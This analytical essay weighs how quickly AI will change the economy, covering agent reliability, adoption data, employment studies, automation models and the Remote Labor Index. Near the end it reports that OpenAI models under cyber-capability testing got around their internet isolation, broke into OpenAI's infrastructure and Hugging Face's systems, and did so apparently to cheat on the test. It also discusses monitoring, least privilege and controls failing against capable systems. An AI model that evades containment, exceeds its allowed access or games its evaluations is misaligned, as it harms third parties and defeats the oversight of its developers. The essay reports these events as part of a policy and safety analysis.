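Narayanan told his audience that AI agents' accuracy had risen sharply over about two years, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but their reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87.

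These ranges somewhat exaggerate how far reliability lags behind accuracy. An agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent, so even a bad agent can start with a high score. The least accurate of the 15 scored 0.80 for consistency of results, better than most of the others. A fairer comparison is how far the worst and best scores fall short of perfect. The shortfall in accuracy drops from 83 points to 20, roughly a factor of four, while the shortfall in reliability drops from 0.31 to 0.13, a bit more than half.

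For a business, the overall score may matter less than the measure of whether agents were more confident when they succeeded than when they failed. A score of 0.5 on this measure means that confidence does not help tell successes from failures. The most accurate agent, which got 80% of tasks right, scored 0.54. A manager who wanted to save labour by having people check only the doubtful cases would have almost no way to find them.

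Higher accuracy could eventually solve the reliability problem, since an agent that never fails is also reliable. In *New Paper*, a post introducing the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that high-stakes unattended work requires between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy. An airline that processes 10,000 refunds a day with 99% accuracy would make 100 mistakes daily. They say they might be wrong, partly because reliability would reach 100% in three years if the current trend continued in a straight line. They don't expect it to, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99% was.

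It is hard to know who will be right about that trend. A Princeton University study found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on its web-browsing questions than the models they replaced. But the study covers only two benchmarks, with one set of agent software for each, and includes no model as recent as GPT-6 Astra. Its results also apply mainly to unattended work. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because programmers check the assistants' code.

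### Users, firms and productivity

People have adopted AI far faster than factories adopted electricity. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users.

Businesses have adopted AI more slowly. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 19.8% of American firms had used AI in the two weeks before answering the bureau's survey in early May. The figure had stayed between 17% and 20% since December. Use was higher in information businesses (39.7%) and in finance and insurance (33.9%), and lower in retail (about 14%). It was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which compiles official data, shows a similar pattern by size in the August survey.

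These figures are not comparable with those from before November 2025, because the survey used to ask whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services and now asks about any business function. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that use under the old question rose by 68% in the year to September 2025.

Most firms are small, so the share of firms that use AI understates the share of people who work at one. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI last winter employed 32% of workers. In a survey of individuals that Allen looked at, about 41% said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Some of them presumably use chatbots that their employers haven't formally adopted.

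The Federal Reserve (2026) found that firms' plans at the start of 2025 predicted the AI adoption rate in June quite well. In the most recent surveys the Census Bureau analysed, between 20% and 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, which would be a modest increase.

So far there is no obvious surge in productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen by 2.1% in a year. This is close to the average since the Second World War and at the low end of the range for the past two years.

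Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the user counts measure the wrong thing because, as they put it in their 2025 guide, "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new capability overnight, but the economic effect depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week. Surveys of doctors are similarly misleading, according to the guide. Most doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. In 2024, 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

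The guide's most striking example partly undercuts its argument. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. This shows that people can have access to a capability without using it. But then OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically when to think, and the guide reports that use rose dramatically. A single product update removed a barrier that had lasted for months, without users having to learn anything.

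### Jobs and earnings

AI could sharply affect the jobs it does best even if it changes the economy slowly on average. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate by researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that America has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005–19 growth trend had continued. There are about 31.9 million such jobs today, compared with about 33.4 million on that trend. White-collar employment has fallen by around 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think employers are hiring fewer people rather than laying people off.

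They caution that AI may not explain the whole gap. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could have caused some of it. These explanations fit the start of the decline better, since it began in April 2023, only five months after ChatGPT came out, when interest rates had been rising for a year. AI could still be part of the reason hiring has not recovered. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in industries that use a lot of AI, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This suggests more of a role for AI, though technology companies are among the heaviest users of AI and also did much of the pandemic hiring.

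Other research on young workers is mixed. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews one study in which firms that adopted AI reduced junior employment relative to senior employment, mainly by hiring fewer juniors. It also cites a study of American household surveys that found no systematic difference between jobs more and less exposed to AI. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that earlier recessions and their aftermaths produced a similar pattern of employment and hiring, so the pattern alone doesn't show why employers changed their behaviour.

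To separate AI's effects from everything else happening in the economy, researchers need to compare similar workers who differ in their exposure to it. The best study of this kind so far comes from Denmark, where the government keeps detailed records of everyone's earnings and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Humlum and Vestergaard linked these records to surveys about chatbots. The surveys, from late 2023 and 2024, covered 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces, across 11 occupations in which chatbots seemed especially useful.

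Humlum and Vestergaard used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much earnings changed after chatbots arrived, both for people who use them and for people who don't, and subtracted one change from the other. This removes any fixed difference between the groups that would distort a direct comparison, since keen users may have been more ambitious or better paid to begin with. The method assumes that the two groups' earnings would otherwise have moved in parallel. To make this more plausible, they also used differences in employers' policies, since a worker doesn't usually choose whether her employer encourages chatbots.

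An earlier version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* found no effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations studied, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. A later version rules out effects larger than 2% after two years, even for heavy users, early adopters and early-career jobs. One reason is that workers saved only about 3% of their time on average, and little of that gain reached their pay. The result is compatible with chatbots being modestly useful, but not with a rapid collapse or boom in the earnings of the workers who used them.

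Work did begin to change in ways these averages don't show. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that most employers in the exposed occupations had started chatbot initiatives, and that new AI-related tasks were widespread. A University of Chicago summary of the paper says these tasks include overseeing AI and connecting it to existing systems. Some users moved into better-paid occupations, but too few to affect the average. This looks like the beginning of adaptation, well before Narayanan thinks it started, although adding tasks to a job is a much smaller change than redesigning a company.

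Evidence from elsewhere is less clear. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compared occupations across European countries and detected no effect of AI on which tasks workers reported gaining or losing. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) also uses difference-in-differences but reports that exposure to AI lowered wages. Its estimate for 2024, however, is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.119). The Danish result is more persuasive because the study follows individual workers and identifies which of them used chatbots, but its surveys are from 2023 and 2024, before agents could do hours of work on their own.

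### Why AI might spread faster than electricity

Critics object to using electricity and personal computers as precedents for AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted in 2026, argues that AI has more in common with smartphones, search engines and social media, which took off within years. New AI software can also reach existing devices immediately.

The rapid spread of smartphones is good evidence that people will adopt AI quickly, but much weaker evidence that AI will change the economy quickly. Most American adults owned a smartphone within about six years of the first iPhone, yet American productivity grew slowly in the 2010s. However, smartphones mostly helped people communicate and find information. They could not take over an accountant's tasks, so their small effect on productivity may be a poor guide to the effect of a technology that can.

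AI can also help with its own adoption, which electricity could not. According to the same reply, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote about 90% of its own code. Such an agent could connect a hospital's old record system to a new product, write the training material and document how each department works. In 2025, OpenAI was still sending engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere with this sort of work. If agents took it over, the product and early-adoption stages could become much shorter.

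It's less clear how much AI could shorten adaptation. An agent can draft a new division of labour for a hospital, but doctors, managers, insurers and regulators still have to accept it. New companies could avoid some of this by organising around AI from the beginning, just as growing industries built electric factories while established manufacturers kept using steam. The speed of change would then depend on how quickly new companies could take customers from old ones. That could be fast in software, where customers can switch suppliers easily, and slow in hospital care, where new providers need buildings and licences.

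A different objection is that slow effects so far don't imply slow effects later. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's impact may arrive gradually "at first". Narayanan's example of electrification supports the objection, because electrification did little for productivity for decades and then helped to transform manufacturing within about ten years. His example of cash machines supports it too. He notes that they made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and the number of tellers grew. But American banks have since cut many teller jobs as customers moved to banking on their phones.

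Neither case shows that a capability milestone caused the acceleration. The productivity surge of the 1920s came from spreading and rearranging electric motors that engineers had invented long before. So Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that effects may speed up sharply and still deny that anyone could tell when from a laboratory's announcement. But they can't use the early years of little economic change to show that no rapid phase will follow.

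Improving reliability could also change the economy faster than "decades" suggests. If many companies are waiting for agents that make fewer than one mistake in a thousand, they may start using them without supervision at about the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to recognise this possibility. In the guide they describe plans for an early-warning system that would detect when agents reach the capability thresholds for "transformative real-world impacts" in particular fields. They consider reaching these thresholds necessary but not always sufficient for large effects, and say it would be a harder test of their views about other barriers.

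### What would count against "decades"

The distinction between access and deep use is reasonable, but it could make the premise impossible to refute. Whenever adoption looked fast, a defender could say that people were not yet using AI deeply enough. Defining deep use in advance would help prevent this.

Narayanan and Kapoor made one short-term prediction in the guide, that the world of 2027 would look "pretty much like the world in 2025". More users, better benchmark scores or a new model would not contradict it. Companies blaming layoffs on AI would not contradict it either, since Narayanan said in the keynote that every such company his team looked at was under financial pressure.

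Software is the best place to look for early evidence, because programmers adopted agents before most other workers. If by 2030 most large companies had stopped buying standard software and had agents build their own, adaptation in that industry would have taken about five years. Narayanan would then be wrong about the stage he expects to take longest, in the field he chose as his example. One industry could be an exception, so a study like the Danish one would also be useful. It would count against him if it found that, in several industries, companies that reorganised around agents pulled far ahead of similar companies that didn't within two or three years.

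Productivity growth would be the clearest evidence of how quickly AI is changing the whole economy. Output per hour in the United States grew by about 3% a year during the internet boom of 1995 to 2004, decades after businesses began buying computers. One exceptional year would prove little, because productivity often jumps during recessions and recoveries. But growth of 4% or more for several years in a row before the mid-2030s, led by the industries that had reorganised most around AI, would be very hard to reconcile with the view that AI will take decades to change the economy.

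## Drop-in remote workers and sudden effects of full automation

So far, companies have had to reorganise their work before AI could change it much. But if an AI agent could take over a job the way a new employee does, a company could skip most of the reorganising, and the effects might arrive in a few years instead of decades. In economic models, automating the last tenth of work can also, under some conditions, raise output far more than automating the first nine tenths, which is a second reason to expect a jump.

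### Agents that join a company like new employees

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described the drop-in remote worker in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. It is an AI agent that joins a company, learns the job as a human recruit would, messages colleagues, uses the company's software and can work independently for weeks to finish a big project. He expected such agents by 2027. He thought models already had most of the necessary intelligence but still needed to absorb a company's documents and history, keep working on a problem for weeks instead of minutes, and use a computer as people do.

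Weaker models need what Aschenbrenner called "schlep", the tedious work of changing procedures and building software around the model. He thought companies might well still be doing this work when the drop-in worker arrived. They would then go from getting little out of AI to automating whole jobs, so the jump in economic value, which he compared to a sonic boom, could be "somewhat discontinuous".

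Suppose current AI could save an insurer's claims staff a fifth of their time, but only after the insurer spent two years connecting it to old record systems. Many insurers would put this off. A drop-in worker would use those systems through the same screens as the staff, so the insurer could try one next month and add two hundred the month after.

Slow adoption makes this jump larger. If companies had already got everything they could out of weaker models, the drop-in worker would add only what those models couldn't do. Aschenbrenner would therefore expect modest adoption figures and results like those of the Danish earnings study shortly before a jump. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the same evidence during decades of gradual change, so it can't settle which of them is right.

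In his July keynote, Narayanan argued against the drop-in idea by comparing it to factory owners replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, which gained them little. But power was usually a small part of a factory's costs, so even a perfect substitute for the engine could not save much. Salaries are the largest cost in most offices, so a drop-in worker could pay for itself without any reorganisation, even if redesigning the office later brought larger gains.

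Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that agents will let companies avoid careful testing. Employers test people too, with interviews and probation, but they can usually assume that someone who has handled forty kinds of insurance claim sensibly won't do something bizarre with a new kind. They can't yet assume this about an agent. But because every copy of an agent is the same, what one insurer learns about it is useful to the others, and testing could get cheaper as agents spread. For the same reason, a flaw nobody noticed would affect every insurer using it at once.

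### How much the last human task matters

A bottleneck task is one that still needs people and so limits the output of everything that depends on it. Suppose an analyst spends ten hours on a report, and AI becomes able to do nine hours of that work instantly. She still spends an hour on each report, so she can write ten in the time one used to take.

If a share *s* of a job's time still needs a person and the rest becomes instant, output per person rises by a factor of 1/*s*, which is 10 when *s* is 10% and 100 when it is 1%. Automating the first half of a job only doubles output, while reducing human work from 2% to 1% of the original time raises output from 50 times the original level to 100 times. Human time limits output until *s* reaches zero.

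This calculation assumes that the job needs its tasks in fixed proportions. In a whole economy, people can partly make up for a scarce thing by using more of a plentiful one, and the elasticity of substitution measures how easily they can do so. An elasticity of zero means fixed proportions. If it is between zero and one, tasks are complements, so having plenty of one helps but cannot make up for having none of another.

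The mathematics is simple when the elasticity is 0.5, because output is then the harmonic mean of the amounts of each task. To find it, one averages 1/*x* over all tasks, where *x* is the amount of a task that gets done, and divides 1 by the result. Suppose people start by doing every task at level 1, so output is 1. Then:

1. Machines take over a fraction *f* of the tasks and do unlimited amounts of them, so 1/*x* falls to zero for those tasks.
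2. People crowd into the remaining 1 − *f* of the tasks, and the level of each rises to 1/(1 − *f*).
3. The average of 1/*x* is now (1 − *f*) × (1 − *f*), so output per worker is (1 − *f*)⁻².

No real economy has unlimited machines, so this is an upper bound. The last column of the table instead assumes that machines can do only ten times the original amount of each automated task.

| Share of tasks automated | Fixed proportions, unlimited machines | Elasticity 0.5, unlimited machines | Elasticity 0.5, limited machines |
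|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 10.9 times |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | 11 times |

Automating the last tasks brings the largest gains, but only if machines are plentiful. If they are limited, automating the last tenth of tasks adds almost nothing, because by then the number of machines, rather than workers, limits output. A company that built the first complete substitute for a human worker would therefore not transform output if it had only enough chips to run a modest number of copies. From then on, though, output could grow as fast as companies could build data centres.

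Whether the approach to full automation feels sudden also depends on how hard the last tasks are to automate. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, finds that in its models growth can stay steady even as automation nears completion, provided that machines take over a constant fraction of the *remaining* tasks each year. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5 and unlimited machines, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year gives growth of about 2% a year, whether machines do 10% of all tasks or 99%.

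If machines instead took over two percentage points of *all* tasks each year, growth would start at about 4% and reach 56% in the year automation went from 90% to 92%. So the formula alone doesn't predict explosive growth. People who expect it also need to believe that the last tasks won't be much harder to automate than the earlier ones.

### Why a company might automate several tasks at once

Sudden change can also come from partial automation. In the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of production, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, one badly done task can ruin the value of all the others. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply this theory to AI in *O-Ring Automation* (2026). When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better, so the value of automating a task depends on which others the company automates. They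 find that a company may need to automate several tasks together, even if the machines improve smoothly.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. A job has three tasks, each done at a quality between 0 and 1, and the finished work is worth $1,000 multiplied by all three qualities. A worker who divides her time equally achieves a quality of one third on each task, so her work is worth $37. With two tasks she would achieve one half on each, and with one she would do it perfectly. Machines cost $150 per task, and her pay is the same in every case.

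When machines reach a quality of 0.58, automating one task would lose the company $5 and automating two would leave it with $36. It does better by keeping the worker on all three. At a quality of 0.59, automating two tasks would leave it with $48, so the company automates both at once. This small improvement in the machines raises the value of the work more than ninefold, from $37 to $348.

The company keeps the worker, because she does the third task perfectly and the machine would not. Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise in this situation, since automation makes the remaining tasks more valuable. They conclude that forecasts that simply add up the tasks AI can do overstate job losses.

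### Wages before and after full automation

Wages could change more suddenly than output. In the calculation with unlimited machines, their work is so plentiful that it costs nothing, so all income goes to the people who do the remaining tasks. If nine tenths of tasks were automated, average pay would be up to 100 times its original level. Once machines could do the remaining tasks too, employers would no longer need to pay people for them.

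Pascual Restrepo analyses what happens after that in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AGI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. As computing power grows, machines take over all the work that growth depends on, though people may keep some other work. Wages approach the cost of the computing that would do the same job, and workers' share of income approaches zero. If the computing to do an accountant's job costs $4 an hour, for example, employers have little reason to pay an accountant more. While chips are scarce, the figure could be much higher, perhaps even above what accountants earn now.

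Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), found that wages collapse if human tasks have some maximum complexity and machines reach it. If there is always enough harder work left for people, wages can rise forever. Wages can also fall well before full automation, when machines take over tasks faster than investors build the equipment that displaced workers need for other work.

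In these models, rising wages are not a reliable sign that no threshold lies ahead. A government that tracked only pay and employment could see good figures for years before a collapse.

### The Remote Labor Index

In October 2025, *Remote Labor Index*, by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, described a test of whether AI can complete paid remote work without help. The test uses 240 freelance projects that professionals had completed, including animated advertisements, architectural plans and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. Each consists of a client's brief, the files the professional worked from and the finished work. On average, the projects took professionals 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less.

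For each project, an agent receives the brief and the files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects. Evaluators judged 46% of AI submissions poor in quality and 36% incomplete. Some agents delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. The score probably rose partly because agents now had more than thirty professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised their work. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos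 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Part of this speed comes from the scoring. A project passes only if all of it is acceptable, so an agent that got nine tenths of every project right would score zero, and fixing the last tenth could take it to 100%. Mazeika and colleagues also ranked agents by whose work came closer to satisfying the client. On that measure, newer models were already improving steadily in 2025, while the automation rate was still barely above zero. But clients don't pay for nearly finished work, so the automation rate is probably the better guide to when AI will start replacing freelancers.

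The bottleneck formula gives a rough estimate of how much a 41.3% success rate would increase a worker's output. In 2025, evaluators needed about 11 minutes to judge a project that had taken a professional 28.9 hours. If a freelancer gave every project to an AI, checked the result, and did the work herself whenever it wasn't good enough, a 41.3% success rate would let her finish about 1.7 times as many projects as before. At 90% she would finish about 9 times as many, and at 100%, when she would only check results, about 150 times as many. This assumes that AI succeeds as often on long projects as on short ones, which is roughly what the Center for AI Safety found. The evaluators had the professional's version beside them, so a real freelancer would need longer to check and would gain less.

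She couldn't simply have another AI do the checking. The Center built an automated judge and tuned it to agree with people about older AI models, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.25%. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, and a judge had to open the 3D model to notice that it was crude and malformed.

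The index also leaves out much of what a remote employee does. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that need conversations with a client, such as tutoring, and jobs that depend on a team, such as project management. They also excluded work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The researchers warn that even an AI with a perfect score might do the excluded work worse than people.

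A freelance project also differs from a job. Every brief in the index comes from a client who has already decided what to ask for. An employee often has to work out what her manager wants, find the colleague who knows why last year's attempt failed, and deal with the consequences if the result is wrong.

The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on Epoch's marking scheme. This doesn't mean that they could do 65% of the tasks, because a research article that misses a third of its requirements may be useless. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that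 neither of those newer models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Ethan Mollick used Fable 5.2 before its release and called it "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). For this purpose, he defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done with a computer. He added that in most jobs, using a computer is one task among many, so AI could meet his definition and still leave a bottleneck task in most people's work.

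### Whether people can keep moving to other work

Narayanan and Kapoor call people "a moving target" because they switch to tasks that AI can't yet do. In his keynote, Narayanan gave the example of radiologists. About ten years ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted they would be practically extinct within five years, but there are now more of them, and they use AI enthusiastically. Machine translation was almost as good as human translation nearly a decade ago, yet the number of translators has stayed roughly stable.

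These examples are evidence against the view that AI will destroy a job as soon as it can do most of the work. They are much weaker evidence about full automation, because radiologists and translators still do things that AI doesn't. The bottleneck models also predict that workers like these can prosper until machines can do everything.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that AI could also take over the new jobs that displaced workers move into. Electronic calculators replaced the clerks who did sums by hand, but when the clerks retrained, the calculators couldn't do their new work. An AI that could do all current remote work would probably have the general abilities needed to learn new jobs as they appeared. If a person needs two years to retrain for a job that an AI can learn in one, retraining would not help her for long.

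The newsletter Import AI (2026) frames the question as a contest between AI's expanding capabilities and people's expanding comparative advantage. Comparative advantage is the principle that someone who is worse at everything can still do useful work, because the better worker has limited time. As long as computing power is scarce, it makes sense to use AI where its lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. The principle guarantees that people will have useful work, but not that the work will pay enough to live on, and Restrepo's result about wages still applies.

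Jobs can also disappear in large numbers long before *s* reaches zero. If people still do 10% of the work in some occupation, each person can produce ten times as much. If customers then want only three times as much, employers need 30% of the people they had before. Demand for software has grown enormously as it became cheaper to write, which is one reason programmers have done well, but demand for legally required audits might hardly grow.

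Narayanan's other reply is that companies will redesign work around people who direct and check machines, as a crane operator does. This is plausible for many jobs, but redesign can also remove human tasks. Phone banking removed much of a teller's work, and a company built around AI agents might not need the meetings and status reports that employees use to keep track of each other's work. So some jobs could become fully automated even if no AI learns to do every part of them.

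Laws can have the opposite effect. If the law requires an engineer to spend an hour reviewing every hundred hours' worth of AI design work before she signs it, output per engineer can't rise more than 100-fold, however good the AI becomes. Aschenbrenner himself thought regulation and social choices could easily slow the use of AI in medicine and law.

### How local thresholds add up

The economy as a whole may have no threshold even if every occupation has one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that useful products able to automate most tasks could arrive at "vastly different times" in different sectors and jobs.

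Suppose 100 occupations of equal size each lose all their human workers within a single year, but not all in the same year. If the dates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of eight years, about 5% of the original jobs disappear in the worst year. National employment then falls smoothly over several decades, and new kinds of work could offset much of the fall. If the standard deviation is one year, about 38% of the jobs disappear in the worst year. Workers in any one occupation lose their jobs just as suddenly in both cases, but a government would have far more time to respond in the first.

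The dates would bunch together if many occupations were waiting for the same improvement. All three abilities Aschenbrenner listed are useful in almost any office job. If insurers, law firms and travel agencies are all holding back because agents can't tell when they have made a mistake, a company that solves this could push them all over the threshold at about the same time. The jump from about 21% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index shows that one new model can make many kinds of project feasible at once, though a project is much smaller than an occupation.

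However, the last task that AI cannot do may also differ between occupations, in which case no single advance would automate them all. The Center for AI Safety found that AI could finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but still could not do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a video game by playing it.

Even if AI improved smoothly, a recession could lead many companies that had put off replacing staff with agents to do so at the same time. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020) that routine jobs in America disappeared mostly during recessions, although the technology that replaced them had been improving all along.

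Drop-in *remote* workers could also raise output only so far by themselves. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (2020) that 37% of American jobs can be done entirely from home. If AI took over all of these jobs and no others, output per worker would rise to at most about 2.5 times its present level, according to the formula with an elasticity of 0.5. Even this assumes unlimited machines and former office workers who do well as nurses, electricians and cooks. If the gain were spread over thirty years, output per worker would grow by about 3% a year, which is fast but has precedents. If it arrived in five years, the growth rate would be about 20% a year.

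## Capability, power and harms that need no wide adoption

An AI agent cannot do office work until somebody gives it a login, however capable it is. Narayanan and Kapoor reason about danger in the same way. Their third premise is that the risk from an AI system depends on the access and authority people give it, so no level of ability could by itself put AI beyond human control. This is plausible for most of what AI does, but much less so when the ability is breaking into computers, or when a single user or laboratory can do the damage.

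### Two lists in one definition

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. In their AI Snake Oil essay, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that his definition combines capability with power. The capabilities include proving unsolved theorems and writing difficult software from scratch, and a developer can test for them in a laboratory. The power comes from the system's connections with the world, which let it act on the internet, give people directions, order materials and direct experiments. Those connections depend on whoever sets up the system.

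Suppose a hospital uses a model to check drug orders. If a pharmacist reviews the model's findings, a mistake wastes a few minutes of her time. If the hospital lets the model send the orders itself, the same mistake could kill a patient, even though the model's capability hasn't changed.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that because people design the environment in which AI works, they can keep it a tool "regardless of capability level". They expect commercial incentives, backed by regulation, to lead people to do so, and see no reason for these incentives to reverse when AI reaches a level labelled AGI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they add that staying in control requires neither technical breakthroughs nor drastic policies, and that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's jobs.

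Self-driving cars are one of their examples. In October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended the company's permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

But people won't necessarily do what the argument says they can do. A company that could keep a dangerous system disconnected might still decide to connect it. And it isn't enough for most companies to be careful if one careless company can seriously harm everyone else.

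### Competition and consumer agents

OpenAI sells always-on personal agents called dots. They run on GPT-6 Astra, according to the model's system card (OpenAI, 2026). Fortune reported in December 2026 that they can browse the web, send email and buy things through any accounts a user connects, and that OpenAI had just opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Meta sells a rival agent. Asking permission before every email makes an agent less useful, so a company that adds checks may lose customers to one that leaves them out.

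The incentives that Narayanan and Kapoor describe work best when customers notice a mistake and know whose fault it was. The public could see what Cruise's car had done in San Francisco. The incentives are weaker when a personal agent sends a tactless email or buys the wrong flight, because the mistake may annoy only one person.

The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, whatever the cautious ones do. It cites an episode in July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after a poorly tested update. The company took Grok down only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions afterwards. People also use AI at work without their employers' approval, so a hospital's careful purchasing committee may have little control over what its doctors type into a chatbot.

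Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an offensive chatbot is not the kind of high-stakes use for which they predict caution. They could also point out that competition hasn't stopped OpenAI from devoting resources to oversight. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors all of Astra's external use of software tools for unauthorised behaviour, which takes significant computing power. Giving an agent access to an inbox also doesn't give it control of critical infrastructure such as a power station.

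The consumer agents are good evidence that competition leads companies to give AI more power, but weaker evidence that companies will give up oversight to do so. How much oversight an agent needs depends on what it could do if it misbehaved, so capability affects how safe it is to grant access, even though it doesn't determine who grants it.

### Abilities that bring access

Persuading people and hacking computers are partly abilities to gain access that nobody meant to give, much as a prisoner who can pick locks may be able to leave his cell, depending on the lock. Most abilities, such as translating Portuguese, give a model no new access as they improve.

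Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, because they think people are already close to the limit. The AI Futures Project sees no reason to put the limit there. The most charismatic person in a city is usually more charismatic than the most charismatic person in a village, and someone who had never left the village would have underestimated how charismatic a person can be.

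An AI might not need to be unusually persuasive to get a password. If one employee in a thousand would give theirs to a stranger, an attacker who asks 3,000 employees has about a 95% chance of getting at least one. A company can reduce this risk without knowing how persuasive the best AI is, by issuing physical security keys or requiring two people to approve sensitive access. These are the sort of controls that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

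A serious real case of AI gaining access by hacking occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI said in its first statement that the models were looking for information to help them cheat on the test.

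A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of this while running with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face had already announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, but did not know which model was responsible (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks, isolated its test systems more strictly and used more computing power for monitoring. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of why the models had behaved that way.

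In Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful models on government orders. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, developers would have to report only a short list of events, and only if they happened outside structured testing. The Hugging Face intrusion began inside a test, so the bill might not have required OpenAI to report it.

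The incident shows that people do not always decide what access AI has. OpenAI had decided that these models should not reach the internet, but they did. The incident also supports part of the premise, however. OpenAI later tested its ordinary product safeguards and believes they would have prevented the attack. If so, the same models would have had much less power in a better-designed environment. OpenAI was judging its own safeguards and already knew what they had to stop, but running the models with fewer safeguards plausibly made a large difference.

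Narayanan and Kapoor can still say that there is no single level of capability at which control fails everywhere. But the incident suggests that any particular set of controls fails at some level of capability. People can raise that level by building better controls, and must keep doing so as AI improves. We can't tell from the distinction between capability and power whether they will succeed.

### Whether controls keep up

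Narayanan and Kapoor favour auditing AI systems, monitoring them and giving them only the access they need for a task, which security engineers call "least privilege". The AI Futures Project agrees that such measures can work while AI is close to human level, but doubts that they can contain much more capable systems that are actively working against their users. It compares the problem to that of an intelligence agency, which needs good computer security but also needs to know whether its own staff are spies. The equivalent for AI is alignment, which here means training a system so that it doesn't try to defeat its controls.

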